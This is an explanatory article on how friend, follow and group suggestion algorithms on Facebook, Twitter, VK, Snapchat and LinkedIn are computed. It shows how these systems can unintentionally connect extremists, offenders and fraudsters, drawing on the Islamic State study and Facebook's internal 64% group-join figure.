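# How friend, follow and group suggestions can assemble harmful communities

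## What link suggestions are and how they differ from content recommendations

A link suggestion is an automated proposal that a user of a social platform connect to a person, account, channel or group. Facebook's "People You May Know" is the most familiar example, and *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2024) calls such features ubiquitous across social media. Most suggestions work as intended, pointing users to an old classmate or a group for people who keep the same breed of dog. But the same features have also helped to assemble communities that do serious harm, though nobody designed them to.

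All of these features draw on the social graph, the network of accounts and groups (its nodes) and the connections between them (its links). In *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), an antitrust ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia used the term more narrowly, for a map of each user's connections to other people on an app, usually people the user knows offline. The graph should also include groups, because two strangers who join the same group can read and answer each other without becoming friends. Some links are mutual, such as a Facebook friendship, which both people must agree to. Others are one-way, such as when someone on Twitter (now X) follows a politician who does not follow back.

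Link suggestions propose friends, accounts to follow or groups to join. A friend suggestion proposes a mutual link. For example, someone who starts a new job and adds three colleagues on Facebook might then see a suggestion for a fourth who is friends with all three. According to a Facebook help page that Gizmodo quoted, mutual friends are the most common reason for a suggestion, and other reasons include shared groups, schools and workplaces, and uploaded phone contacts.

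A follow suggestion proposes a one-way link. For example, a reader who follows two cookery writers on Twitter sees a third suggested in a box beside the timeline. *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure* (Su, Sharma and Goel, 2016) describes this box, "Who to Follow", which Twitter launched in July 2010. It typically showed three accounts at a time and often named the mutual contacts who already followed them. A suggestion to subscribe to a channel, which broadcasts to its subscribers, works in much the same way.

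A group recommendation suggests that a user join a group. For example, a man might see a local gardening group in his feed because he has been reading posts about allotments and his sister is a member. Meta's *Facebook Suggested Groups AI system* lists these two sources of candidates: groups that a user's friends have joined, and groups related to topics the user has recently engaged with.

All three kinds rely on homophily, the tendency of similar people to form connections. Friends often share an age, a town, a religion or an enthusiasm, so someone's friends are a fair guide to what that person is like. A system can therefore group people by an interest that none of them has declared. In *Scaling Graph Neural Networks for Friend Recommendation*, Utushkin, Ovsiannikov and D'yakonov (2026) found that a user's position in the graph at VK, a large Russian social network, predicted accepted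 suggestions far better than profile details did. Similarity is sometimes a direct input. Meta lists the similarity between a user and a group's members among the signals that help predict whether the user will join.

### Why platforms want links

A newcomer with no connections has little to look at and nobody to talk to. In *I Know You'll Be Back*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2018) followed half a million people who joined Snapchat in one country during the first two weeks of August 2017, and counted anyone who did nothing in the second week after registering as having left. Active newcomers were very unlikely to leave if they had large, dense circles of friends, many of whom were among the best-connected users in the country. The two groups that left most often were people who tried the photo lenses and had almost no ties to well-connected users, and people who had apparently joined at a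 friend's invitation but had small, sparse circles and did little once they arrived.

Those groupings mix activity with friendship, so they don't show how much the friends themselves contributed. *Online Actions with Offline Impact* (2016) comes somewhat closer by comparing users of an activity-tracking app who joined its social network with similar users who did not. After a year, retention was 17% higher among the joiners, though matching cannot rule out that they were keener to begin with. *Beyond Personalization* (2019), a survey of recommender research, cites more direct evidence from companies' internal social networks, where showing newcomers people to connect with raised both engagement and retention.

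Facebook's staff held this view by November 2008, when they wrote in a company document that "it is not until all your friends are on the network" that a user can really enjoy it. The FTC, the US consumer protection and antitrust agency, used the document in its case against Meta.

Bluesky, a younger rival to X, addressed the same problem by letting users, rather than an algorithm, write the suggestions. Its "starter packs", introduced in June 2024, are shareable lists of accounts that a newcomer can follow all at once. *Bootstrapping Social Networks* (2025) reports that only about 4% of users had used the follow-all button by the end of that year. Yet *Who Belongs Together?* (2026) reports that at their peak the packs produced up to 43% of a day's new follows. Starter packs show that people will accept connections in bulk when someone offers them.

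Links also continue to bring users new content. When VK tested its new friend-ranking model on live traffic for two weeks, friend additions from suggestions rose by 16% and total time in the content feed rose by 0.28%. The model did not rank the feed, so Utushkin and colleagues attributed the extra time to users having more friends. The increase in time is small, but it comes from a controlled comparison and would be valuable to a platform with a large user base.

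Americans now spend only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on content from friends, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found, and most of the rest goes to videos from strangers. Sharing between friends has largely moved to private messages. Links still matter, but people increasingly use them to communicate privately, where outsiders see less of what is shared. Snapchat's engineers measure their friend suggestions partly by whether they lead to this kind of communication. *GiGL* (2025), which describes the company's graph-learning system, lists among its results both new friendships and new friendships in which the two people go on to message each other.

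Aral, Benzell and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Social Media Network Effects*, asked 19,923 US users of Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X how much money they would need to give up a platform for a month, and paid a few of them, chosen at random, to do it. The average ranged from $78 for X to $101 for Facebook, and the researchers attributed 20% to 34% of the value to users' own connections. Users with twice as many Facebook friends valued the platform at about $5 more a month. The estimate treats going from 10 friends to 20 the same as going from 500 to 1,000, so each friend is worth more to someone who has few. The $5 probably overstates the value of suggested friends, because people who enjoy Facebook collect more friends there anyway, and participants valued family and close friends well above contacts they knew only online.

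### What changes when the suggestion is a person

A content recommendation proposes something to read or watch. It uses much of the same methods as link suggestion, and both typically rank candidates by a predicted response, but the consequences of a mistake are quite different.

Accepting a link suggestion usually has longer-lasting effects than watching a recommended video. Someone who watches a video to the end has agreed to nothing further, but someone who accepts a friend or joins a group can keep receiving posts, notifications and messages until somebody ends the connection. Utushkin and colleagues call friendship a "slowly-changing signal" compared with engagement in a feed, which lets them update their model's representation of each user on a schedule instead of minute by minute. Because links change slowly, a bad suggestion can also go on having effects long after the system has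 stopped making it.

A suggested link also involves a second person, who did not ask for it. In *Near, Far, Wherever You Are*, a writer at Real Life magazine recounts matching with a woman on Tinder, a dating app that hides surnames, and swapping phone numbers with her. That evening she appeared at the top of his People You May Know list with her surname and job title, both of which she had kept from him on Tinder. This is one anecdote, and he does not establish which signal produced the suggestion, but it shows how a suggestion can expose the person suggested. The user who sees the suggestion can dismiss it, but the person suggested may never learn that it appeared.

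Becoming friends requires the suggested person's consent, but that comes only after the system has shown a stranger their name, photograph and perhaps some mutual friends. Following a public account requires no consent. The suggested person also has limited control over being suggested. Meta's *Facebook People You May Know AI system* explains that users can restrict friend requests to friends of friends, which also restricts whose suggestions they appear in, but none of the controls it lists removes a person from other people's suggestions altogether. When someone joins a suggested group, the other party is the group's whole membership.

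Accepting a suggestion also affects later suggestions. Suppose Ana has 200 friends and Ben has 300, with none in common, and Facebook suggests Ben to Ana because they belong to the same group. If Ana sends a request and Ben accepts, Ben's 300 friends become friends of Ana's friend, and Ana's 200 become friends of Ben's friend. A system that proposes friends of friends then has up to 500 new pairs to suggest.

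It may also make those pairs more likely to connect. In a field experiment on social media, *Tendencies toward triadic closure* (2025) had a research account follow people and recorded who followed it back. Some of these people, chosen at random, already had a tie to another account that followed the research account, and they were 35% more likely to follow back. Comparisons with several control groups traced the difference to the small on-screen cue of a possible mutual follower. So each new link can add candidates and give people a reason to accept them.

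Two well-known suggestion features changed the networks where they were launched. *Identifying Platform Effects in Social Media Data* (Malik and Pfeffer, 2016) examines friendships in Facebook's New Orleans network around 26 March 2008, the day People You May Know appeared. New links per day nearly doubled, and each new link closed 63% more triangles (sets of three people who are all connected to one another). An earlier analysis of the same data, which Malik and Pfeffer summarise, found that most of the increase came from links that could have formed more than six months earlier but had not. On Twitter, daily new follows rose 22%, from 7.7 million in the four weeks before Who to Follow launched to 9.5 million in the four weeks after. Su and colleagues could find no other major product launch at the time to explain the increase.

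Both are before-and-after comparisons, and neither shows how the networks would look years later without the features. They do show that a platform's own features partly shape the graph it learns from. Content recommenders have a similar problem, since they learn from clicks on items they selected. But accepting a link also changes who can reach whom, which clicking on a video does not.

### Three patterns of harm

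The evidence of harm falls into three patterns. Link suggestions can bring like-minded people together, so that extremists who had never heard of one another become friends or join the same group. They can lead offenders to victims, most seriously by showing children's accounts to adults who mean to abuse them. They can also lead buyers to sellers, so that customers, suppliers and accomplices in illicit trade and fraud find each other with little need to advertise.

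The people harmed by a link suggestion may be in no position to object to it. Two extremists both want to connect, as do a buyer and a seller of stolen goods. They accept each other's requests and have lively conversations, so the platform's usual measures count the suggestion as a good one. The people they injure are not part of the connection and do not appear in the data. A child who accepts a stranger's request does appear, but the acceptance looks like any other.

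### What "unintentionally" means

A link suggestion system assembles a harmful community unintentionally when it is designed to maximize acceptance or engagement and the community is a by-product. VK's model, for example, is trained on data that label a suggestion a success if it leads to a new friendship and a failure if the user ignores or hides it. The label is the same whether the new friends are cousins or arms traffickers. Platforms add safeguards, such as Meta's removal of profiles that may break its rules before it shows suggestions. A filter on profiles can still miss a harmful pairing, because each profile may look harmless by itself.

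Robert Postings studied Islamic State supporters on Facebook for the Counter Extremism Project, a campaign group. He said that the company, in its desire to connect as many people as possible, had "inadvertently created a system which helps connect extremists and terrorists". Facebook's spokesman replied that the company worked aggressively to keep terrorists off the platform and that there was "no easy technical fix". As reported in The National's *Facebook 'suggested friends' connects ISIS extremists*, the reply covered removing people and content but not the suggestions themselves.

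Deliberate recruitment is a separate case. A recruiter may join groups and befriend sympathisers in order to appear in suggestions shown to the sympathisers' friends. The system works as it does for any other user, and the platform may not know about the recruitment. It is different again when staff report that a feature is introducing extremists to each other and managers keep it running unchanged. The company has then decided to tolerate those connections, even though it did not set out to create them.

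One case can involve all of this. For example, a recruiter adds fifty sympathisers by hand, the software suggests the recruiter to their friends, and the company leaves an analyst's warning unanswered for a year. Each part needs different evidence. Records of the system's suggestions can establish the by-product, the recruiter's messages can establish the recruiting, and probably only internal documents can establish what the company knew and when. Even those documents may not settle the question, because a company can know that some of its suggestions lead to harm without knowing which ones, or what it would lose by stopping them.

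## How the suggestions are computed

VK has about 194 million active users, who could form nearly 19 quadrillion pairs. No platform can score every pair, so the system narrows the options in stages, which Utushkin and colleagues describe as a funnel. It first picks a limited set of people for each user, a step called candidate generation. It then ranks them by how likely the user is to respond and shows the top few. When the user accepts a suggestion, the system adds the new link to its graph and computes later suggestions from the updated version.

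### Inputs

The most useful input is the graph. VK's ranking model adds only three details about each user: gender, age and number of friends. Utushkin and colleagues tested how often different versions of the model ranked a suggestion the user had accepted above one the same user had passed over. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A version with only the three details scored 52%. A version with only a learned identifier for each user, which captures the user's place in the graph, scored 60%, and the full model scored 63%. The scores look modest, probably because VK had already judged every suggestion in the test plausible enough to show.

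*GiGL* describes a Snapchat friend-recommendation graph that covers about 900 million users, with 249 features for each user and 19 for each link.

Suggestions also draw on address books. LinkedIn uses contacts that members import from their email and phones, according to VentureBeat's *LinkedIn says it reduced bias in its connection suggestion algorithm*. For Facebook, Meta lists among its signals whether the suggested person has uploaded the user's contact details, so a person who has never shared an address book can still get suggestions because of somebody else's. Meta's *Instagram Suggested Accounts AI system* says that disconnecting contact syncing stops suggestions based on the user's own contact list, but it does not mention other people's lists.

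Platforms also record what people do. Facebook's signals include how often users open a person's profile when the feature suggests that person, and how recently the person was active. Instagram looks for accounts related to topics and products the user has recently engaged with. Snapchat's engineers began with a graph of friendships but found old friendships were a poor guide to new ones, so they kept only links between users who had recently interacted. *GiGL* reports that this change alone raised three of the company's main measures of friend suggestion by 5.8% to 10.8%.

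### Finding candidates through shared contacts

Most systems look first among friends of friends, because two people who share a contact tend to connect, a pattern called triadic closure. *Supervised Random Walks* (Backstrom and Leskovec, 2010) examined Iceland's Facebook network, which included 174,000 people, or 55% of the population, and found that 92% of new friendships joined two people who already had a mutual friend. The share is probably lower elsewhere, because Iceland is small and its average user had 168 friends, but the paper puts it above half for online social networks generally.

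*Building Near Realtime Contextual Recommendations for Active Communities on LinkedIn* (Raghavan, 2018) reports that LinkedIn also starts with friends of friends. Facebook adds people from the user's groups. Instagram's candidates include followers of accounts the user already follows, so two strangers who follow the same obscure account can become candidates for each other without a mutual friend.

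This still leaves too many people. Some Facebook users have several million friends of friends, so the system needs a quick way to tell the promising ones from the rest. *A Survey of Link Recommendation for Social Networks* (2015) divides the available methods into those that measure how close two people are in the graph and those that learn from examples. The simplest measure of closeness counts the contacts that two people share:

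$$\text{CN}(u,v)=|N(u)\cap N(v)|$$

Here $N(u)$ is the set of user $u$'s contacts. The trouble with a plain count is that it treats all shared contacts alike. Two people who both know a celebrity with a million followers may have nothing else in common, while two people who both know a recluse probably move in the same small circle. Lada Adamic and Eytan Adar published a measure in 2003 that allows for this by giving each shared contact $z$ less weight the more links that contact has:

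$$\text{AA}(u,v)=\sum_{z\in N(u)\cap N(v)}\frac{1}{\ln |N(z)|}$$

Suppose Lena has two contacts on the fringe of some scene, Omar with 20 links and Pia with 30. She also belongs to a group with a million members, which we can treat as a contact with a million links. Carl knows both Omar and Pia, so his Adamic-Adar score is 1/ln 20 + 1/ln 30, or about 0.63. Ruth shares only the group with Lena, so her score is 1/ln 1,000,000, or about 0.07. A plain count of shared contacts would give Carl 2 and Ruth 1, but his Adamic-Adar score is almost nine times hers.

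Shared contacts who have few links count most, which is usually what users want. If Omar and Pia restore harpsichords, Carl probably does too, and Lena will be glad to meet him. The suggestion is just as accurate if Omar and Pia sell stolen card numbers, since Carl is then likely to sell them too. The formula uses only the number of links each shared contact has, so Carl's score is 0.63 in both cases.

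The penalty for popularity is also fairly mild. An organiser with 5,000 links would add 0.12 to the score of anyone who shared that contact with Lena, about a third of what Omar adds. Members of a scene centred on a few highly connected organisers can therefore still get high scores if they share several of those organisers as contacts.

Adamic-Adar is an old measure, but VK still used it in 2026 to find candidates, along with counts of user behaviour and a learned model. Backstrom and Leskovec note that it did best in an earlier comparison of dozens of such measures. Lena's example simplifies how groups are treated. VK's published friendship graph contains only people, and Meta says that it draws candidates from shared groups but not how much a small group counts compared with a large one. Meta also says that Facebook leaves out groups with very few members when it suggests groups, but it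 mentions no such minimum in its description of friend suggestions.

### Random walks and "Who to Follow"

Another way to measure closeness is to imagine someone wandering through the graph from Lena's account, choosing a link at random at each step. Every so often the walker jumps back to Lena and starts again. The people whom the walker visits most often are the closest to her. Engineers know this method as personalised PageRank, after the measure Google used to rank web pages, and the score of each account $v$ for a starting user $s$ satisfies:

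$$p_v=\alpha\,\mathbf{1}(v=s)+(1-\alpha)\sum_{u\in N(v)}\frac{p_u}{|N(u)|}$$

The restart probability $\alpha$ controls how far the walker moves from the starting user. The term $\mathbf{1}(v=s)$ equals 1 for the starting user and 0 for everyone else. When $\alpha$ is close to 1, the ranking of friends of friends depends almost entirely on two-step walks. When $\alpha$ is 0, the starting user no longer affects the score, and if links are mutual, the score depends only on how many links a person has.

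Suppose Lena has 50 links, counting the group. A two-step walk from her has a 1 in 50 chance of going to Omar and then a 1 in 20 chance of going on to Carl. Adding the route through Pia makes the chance of reaching Carl 1/50 × (1/20 + 1/30), or 1 in 600. The chance of reaching Ruth through the group is 1 in 50 million. The walk is therefore about 83,000 times as likely to reach Carl as Ruth, while Carl's Adamic-Adar score is only about nine times Ruth's, because the walk divides by the number of links and Adamic-Adar divides only by its logarithm. Longer walks would narrow the gap if Lena and Ruth had other, more distant ties, but random walks strongly favour small circles.

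Twitter built "Who to Follow" on this idea. *WTF* (Gupta, Goel and colleagues, 2013) describes how three engineers built the service in a few months. They kept the whole follow graph in the memory of a single server, with identical copies on other machines, and loaded a new snapshot every day. For each user, the system ran random walks to find about 500 closely connected accounts, which the engineers called the user's "circle of trust". It then listed every account that members of this circle followed.

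To rank that list, the engineers adapted a web search method called SALSA. *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization* (Cinus, Minici and colleagues, 2021) describes the calculation. It places the circle on the left and the accounts that the circle follows on the right. The user starts with a score of 1, and everyone else on the left starts with 0. Each person on the left divides their score equally among the accounts they follow on the right. Each account on the right then divides its score equally among its followers on the left. The user also gets a fixed bonus, which keeps the results personal. These steps repeat until the scores settle.

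Each account divides its score equally among its followers in the circle, so a follower gets half the score of an account with two followers but only a four-hundredth of the score of an account with 400. As with Adamic-Adar, two users therefore look much more similar if they follow the same obscure account than if they follow the same celebrity. Twitter used the right-hand scores to suggest accounts to follow and the left-hand scores to suggest people similar to the user. Someone who followed a few fringe figures could therefore see suggestions for more such figures and for other people who followed them.

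Gupta and colleagues could not say for certain why the method worked so well. They suggest that it matches the circular nature of taste, in which people follow accounts that similar people follow and are similar because they follow the same accounts. The standard version of the service blended SALSA with other algorithms, about 20 in all. By 2013 the team was building a replacement that added retweets, favourites and mentions to the graph and used a trained model to rescore the candidates. Twitter published code for its friend recommender in 2023, but Duskin and colleagues note that key parameters and the trained models were missing. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the code how much weight the original methods still carry.

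### Learning which links matter

A plain random walk treats all of Lena's links alike, although she may message Omar every day and have forgotten Pia. Backstrom and Leskovec, who worked at Facebook and Stanford University, trained a model to give each link a strength, so that the walker would follow strong links more often. The model used how old the friendship was, which friend had sent the request, how likely the two were to communicate or look at each other's profiles in a given week, and how many friends they shared with the starting user.

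To train it, they took users whose later friendships they already knew. For each user, they compared every person $d$ whom the user went on to befriend with every person $l$ whom the user did not, and looked for the weights $w$ that minimised:

$$F(w)=\|w\|^2+\lambda\sum_{d,\,l}h(p_l-p_d)$$

The penalty $h$ rises when someone the user did not befriend scores higher than someone the user did befriend. The term $\|w\|^2$ penalizes large weights, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the relative importance of the two.

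The researchers tried this on 200 Icelandic users, half for training and half for testing, and predicted whom they would befriend between November 2009 and January 2010. Of the 20 people the model ranked highest for each user, an average of 7.57 became friends. The average was 6.80 for the plain random walk and 7.35 for Adamic-Adar, so learning helped only a little. All 200 users had added more than 20 friends in that time, so success rates for ordinary users would be lower. The paper does not report that Facebook deployed the model.

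The model gave the most weight to time. Someone who has just made a friend has probably also met some of that friend's friends, so a new link influences suggestions most right after it forms. Backstrom and Leskovec also found that two people on Facebook were about 50% more likely to become friends if the friends who connected them were friends with each other. Among physicists who write papers together, the same pattern made a new link 37% less likely. A system that learns from the Facebook data will therefore tend to suggest people from circles that are already tightly knit.

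### Embeddings and graph neural networks

Most of the recent engineering papers describe learned embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers representing a user, and people who are likely to connect have similar lists. The system scores a pair by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. If Lena's list is (0.9, 0.1) and Carl's is (0.8, 0.3), their score is 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75. Someone with (0.1, 0.9) would score 0.18 with Lena. Real lists are longer. VK uses 128 numbers and keeps two lists for each user, one for receiving suggestions and one for being suggested to others.

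A graph neural network computes each user's embedding, a list of numbers, from the graph. The embedding starts from the user's identifier and profile details. The network then mixes in the embeddings of the user's friends, giving some friends more weight than others. Repeating this step brings in information from friends of friends. VK does it twice, sampling up to 30 friends each time, so a user's embedding can reflect up to 30 friends and 900 friends of friends. Training adjusts the network's weights until pairs who accepted a suggestion score higher than pairs who did not.

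Embeddings allow a platform to suggest people who share no contacts with the user. Snapchat used to find candidates by tracing links outwards from each user, for instance to friends of friends. It now searches mainly for people with similar embeddings. Its engineers then found that searching with the user's own embedding returned too narrow a range of people, so they searched with the embeddings of the user's friends instead. *GiGL* reports gains of 10.2% and 13.9% in two of the company's measures. In Lena's case, such a search would look for people who resemble Omar or Pia. If Omar is the most committed member of the scene, the search could suggest more of its core members to her.

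*LiGNN* (Borisyuk, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a LinkedIn graph in which members engage with posts, jobs, groups, companies and each other. Utushkin and colleagues report that the system also supports LinkedIn's connection suggestions. Joining a group or responding to a post can bring two members closer together in a graph like this, even if they never interact.

Snapchat's engineers also reused their friend-suggestion embeddings to detect users who break the rules. Adding the embeddings improved two measures of what the company calls bad actor detection by 25.9% and 27.1%. *GiGL* attributes such gains to the social information in the embeddings. The likely reason is that rule-breakers have similar positions in the graph, perhaps because they know each other or approach the same kinds of people. If so, a search for similar users would tend to suggest them to one another, unless a suggestion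 filter (a rule or classifier that keeps accounts or pairs out of suggestions) removed them.

### Ranking by predicted acceptance

After candidate generation, a separate model usually puts the remaining people in order. It can take Adamic-Adar scores, embeddings and dozens of other signals into account, but it needs a ranking objective, the quantity by which it orders them. A typical one for friend suggestions looks like this:

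$$\text{score}(u,v)=P(\text{request})\times P(\text{acceptance}\mid\text{request})\times E[\text{later activity}\mid\text{link}]$$

The first term is the chance that user $u$ sends a request to $v$, the second is the chance that $v$ accepts it, and the third is how much activity the platform expects from the new link. No platform has published this exact formula, but several have published parts of it.

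LinkedIn comes closest. Raghavan lists the chance of an invitation and the chance of its acceptance among the features that predict whether two members will connect. The company changed its measure of success from invitations sent to invitations sent and accepted. A later slide multiplies the chance of connecting by (1 + α × the chance of a conversation once connected), where α sets how much conversations count. The QCon abstract for the talk, *Nearline Recommendations for Active Communities @LinkedIn*, describes this work as predicting how a new connection will affect overall activity on the site.

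Facebook predicts whether the user will send a friend request and whether the recipient will accept it. Sometimes it also predicts whether the user will send more requests from the same row of suggestions. Meta does not say how it combines these predictions, so it is an inference that Facebook multiplies them. One of the predictions Meta lists for Instagram is whether the user will follow an account, be followed back, and then see something the account has posted. VK's new model predicts only whether a suggestion will lead to a friendship.

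Gupta and colleagues at Twitter first measured the share of suggestions that users followed, but this counted a follow the same whether or not the user ever looked at the account again. They therefore added a measure of how much users engaged with an account after following it. This gave a better idea of whether a suggestion had improved someone's timeline, though the results took longer to arrive.

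None of these terms measures what the two people will do together. Suppose there are two candidates left to suggest to a seller of stolen card numbers. An old classmate has a 10% chance of receiving a request, a 60% chance of accepting it and an expected two messages in the following month. A fellow seller has chances of 20% and 80% and an expected 15 messages. The classmate scores 0.1 × 0.6 × 2 = 0.12, and the fellow seller scores 0.2 × 0.8 × 15 = 2.4. These figures are invented, but any similar set would rank the fellow seller first. Including later activity in the objective makes the problem worse here, because people who commit crimes together have a lot to discuss.

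VK takes into account which suggestions users have hidden, and Facebook takes into account how many requests the suggested person has declined. These signals help with suggestions that one person does not want, such as a former partner. They do not help when both people welcome a harmful connection, and a filter that checks each profile separately may not help either. An engineer could add a term for harm to the objective, and some researchers have tried related changes, but the term would require data that a record of accepted requests does not contain.

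Group recommendations work similarly but use different predictions. Facebook estimates how likely a user is to join a group, skip it, dismiss it or comment in it. The score also reflects how often people join the group and how many members it has, according to Meta. A harmful group that attracts many eager members would do well on most of these measures if it got past the filter that Facebook applies before scoring.

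### Display

The way a suggestion appears affects whether people accept it. *Beyond Personalization* cites research in which users felt more comfortable accepting a suggestion and sending the invitation when they could see evidence of a connection, such as documents that both people had worked on. On a social platform, the evidence is often the name of a mutual friend. For Lena, "Omar and Pia know Carl" both explains the suggestion and serves as an endorsement, although neither Omar nor Pia has recommended him.

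Showing suggestions also produces data for the next round of training. Twitter's apps logged each suggestion with its position in the list, where it appeared and which algorithm had produced it, so engineers could compare algorithms by the follows they generated. Fewer people usually notice suggestions lower in the list, so a model that ignores position may wrongly infer that users didn't want to follow someone they never noticed. Meta uses a group's position in the list as one signal for predicting whether a user will join it.

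### How accepted suggestions change the next ones

Suppose Lena sends Carl a request and he accepts. Carl now has 25 links instead of 24, so as a shared contact he adds 1/ln 25, or 0.31, to the score of everyone he knows. He knows Dora, who also knows Omar, and she now leads the list. He also knows Finn, who knows Dora but none of Lena's original contacts. If Lena adds Dora too, Dora's links go from 17 to 18, and she adds another 1/ln 18, or 0.35, to Finn's score.

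| Candidate | Score at the start | After Lena adds Carl | After Lena adds Dora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carl (knows Omar and Pia) | 0.63 | now a contact | now a contact |
| Dora (knows Omar and Carl) | 0.33 | 0.64 | now a contact |
| Finn (knows Carl and Dora) | 0 | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| Ruth (shares only the large group) | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

At the start, Finn shared no contacts with Lena, so a search among her friends of friends would not have found him. After Lena accepts two suggestions, he scores higher than Carl did at the top of the list. Ruth's score has not changed, but she has dropped from third of four candidates to last, far behind Finn. Lena did not search for any of these people or state an interest in their scene.

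A model that gives extra weight to recent friendships, as the one trained on Icelandic data did, would push Dora and Finn up even faster. Utushkin and colleagues point out that a single new link can also change the embeddings of many users, because each user's embedding depends on their friends and friends of friends. So Lena's friendship with Carl can affect suggestions for people who know neither of them well.

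The training data is also part of the loop. VK trained its model on 1.4 billion suggestions that users had seen, so the model learned from pairs that earlier versions of the system had chosen. If people like Lena keep accepting people like Carl, the next version will rate such pairs more highly. The system has no record of whether the pairs it never suggested would have got on. Cinus and colleagues call this kind of process a "vicious loop" when it joins like-minded people, though whether it divides a whole network depends on how people were initially connected.

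Users can interrupt the loop. On Instagram, dismissing a suggestion or unfollowing an account affects later suggestions, and hiding a suggested group on Facebook makes similar groups less likely to appear. But this relies on users disliking what they see, and someone enjoying a new circle of friends has no reason to dismiss its members.

How fast the loop runs depends on the platform. VK takes about six and a half hours to recompute the embeddings of all its users. Twitter's original system used daily snapshots, but it had separate algorithms for new users that could base suggestions on accounts they had just followed. Instagram may show a list of similar accounts as soon as a user follows one. Raghavan explains that LinkedIn moved to near-real-time suggestions because people tend to build their networks in a few long sessions. The change brought one of the largest increases in connections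 across the site. On a platform that updates this quickly, Lena could get from Carl to Finn in a single session.

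## Extremists: friend suggestions, channel suggestions and group recommendations

Lena is invented, but two researchers had a similar experience on Facebook while studying supporters of Islamic State (IS), the jihadist group that once ruled large parts of Iraq and Syria. *Spiders of the Caliphate* (Waters and Postings, 2018) recounts that Gregory Waters befriended one pro-IS account and then received dozens of others as friend suggestions. Robert Postings liked several ordinary news pages about the Philippines and the city of Marawi, which IS fighters had captured. Facebook then began suggesting IS supporters and fighters based in the Philippines, within a few hours according to The National.

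Two other profiles that the pair used received similar suggestions. One had befriended three IS supporters, and the other had befriended none, although the pair had used it to view supporters' profiles.

### Friend suggestions among Islamic State supporters

The researchers wanted to map IS's supporters on Facebook, not to test Facebook's suggestions. They searched for place names and for newly released propaganda together with words of approval, and looked through pages that supported the group. They counted an account as a supporter if, for example, it posted propaganda with an approving caption, used a pro-IS name or repeatedly liked pro-IS posts. They then checked who else had liked or shared a supporter's posts, and looked at part of the supporter's friend list. Between October 2017 and March 2018 they recorded 1,000 supporters with ties to 96 countries. They found 5,347 friendships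 or follows among them, so the average supporter was linked to nearly 11 others.

The map does not show how those links began. The line between two supporters would look the same whether they had met in Syria, found each other through a search or accepted a suggestion. The sample would probably look well connected anyway, because the researchers often followed one supporter to the next. The Telegraph's *Facebook accused of introducing extremists to one another through 'suggested friends' feature* reported that Facebook had helped introduce "thousands" of extremists. The study cannot support that number, because it covered 1,000 accounts and did not trace their links back to suggestions.

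Waters and Postings describe one recruiter who they think probably found his target through a friend suggestion. In March 2017 a man in New York, who was not a Muslim, accepted a friend request from an Indonesian IS supporter. Twelve days later the Indonesian asked him about his religion. Over the following months the Indonesian posted pictures on the American's page, first of Qurans that had survived in damaged buildings and later of children in an IS training camp. The American liked the openly pro-IS pictures and went on to befriend dozens of supporters, including active fighters in the Philippines. If Waters and Postings are right, the software introduced the two men and the Indonesian then did the recruiting, but they do not explain why they think a suggestion was involved.

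The firmest evidence is therefore the suggestions that the researchers' own four profiles received. Facebook suggested IS supporters and active fighters to them, including one who had listed Abu Sayyaf, an IS affiliate in the Philippines, as his employer. These results don't show how often this happened to other people. The researchers had spent months looking at supporters' profiles, which may have influenced what Facebook showed them. They also had no comparison profile that liked the same news pages but had never looked at an IS supporter's profile, so it is unclear whether an ordinary reader curious about Marawi would have seen any of the same people.

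The researchers checked every visible friend of the supporters they had found in Madagascar and in Trinidad and Tobago, 21 people in each country, and found that both networks were almost completely separate from the rest. A system that looks for friends of friends would have had no route between them, so it can add connections within a network much more easily than it can join two networks that share no members.

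Facebook's spokesman responded to the study partly by saying that automated systems had found 99% of the IS and Al Qaeda content that the company removed. That percentage covers only removed content, so it doesn't show how much Facebook missed. Brian Fishman, who managed Facebook's counterterrorism policy, had told the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point in 2017 that a count of removals means little if nobody knows how much there was to remove. Facebook had taken down 430 of the 1,000 accounts by 5 March 2018, and 537 by the time Gilbert (2018) covered the study for VICE News. The company did not answer Gilbert's questions about the study.

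Fishman also described how Facebook used friendships to find terrorists. Its software would "fan out" from accounts it had disabled for terrorism and look for others that were friends with many of them. This worked because terrorists cluster online, as they do offline. Friend suggestions rely on the same clustering. By 2017, Facebook could therefore spot some of the accounts that it should not suggest to anyone, though Fishman did not say whether People You May Know used the results.

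Facebook was still suggesting extremists several years later. The Tech Transparency Project's *A Year After Capitol Riot, Facebook Remains an Extremist Breeding Ground* (2022) reports that the feature offered the watchdog's researchers several accounts whose profile photos included "III%", the symbol of the Three Percenters, an anti-government militia movement that Facebook had banned. Here too, the suggestions went to people investigating militias.

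### How to read the 64% figure

The best-known figure on group recommendations comes from a 2016 internal Facebook presentation, quoted in Horwitz's *Facebook Knew Calls for Violence Plagued ‘Groups,’ Now Plans Overhaul* (2021). A company researcher, who had found that extremist content was swamping large political groups in Germany, wrote that "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools". Counter Extremism Project's *Facebook Blocks Measures Aimed At Curbing Presence Of Extremist Groups* (2020), citing earlier press reports, adds that extremist material was thriving in more than a third of German political groups and that most of the activity came from two features, "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover". Neither account makes clear whether the 64% covers Germany alone or all of Facebook.

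The figure alone does not show that the tools favoured extremist groups. To tell whether they did, we would need to know what share of all group joins came from recommendations, and neither account gives it. Suppose users joined groups a million times, and 10,000 of those joins were to extremist groups. Recommendations would account for 6,400 of the 10,000. The table compares two possible shares for groups in general.

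| | Recommendations produce 60% of all joins | Recommendations produce 30% of all joins |
|---|---|---|
| Joins from recommendations | 600,000 | 300,000 |
| Share of these that are to extremist groups | 1.07% | 2.13% |
| Joins by other routes | 400,000 | 700,000 |
| Share of these that are to extremist groups | 0.90% | 0.51% |
| First share divided by second | 1.2 | 4.1 |

If 60% of all group joins came from recommendations, people joined extremist groups much as they joined gardening groups, and recommendations were how most people found groups. If the share was 30%, a join that came from a recommendation was about four times as likely to be to an extremist group as any other join. That would suggest the tools were especially good at filling extremist groups, perhaps because such groups had lively discussions and eager members.

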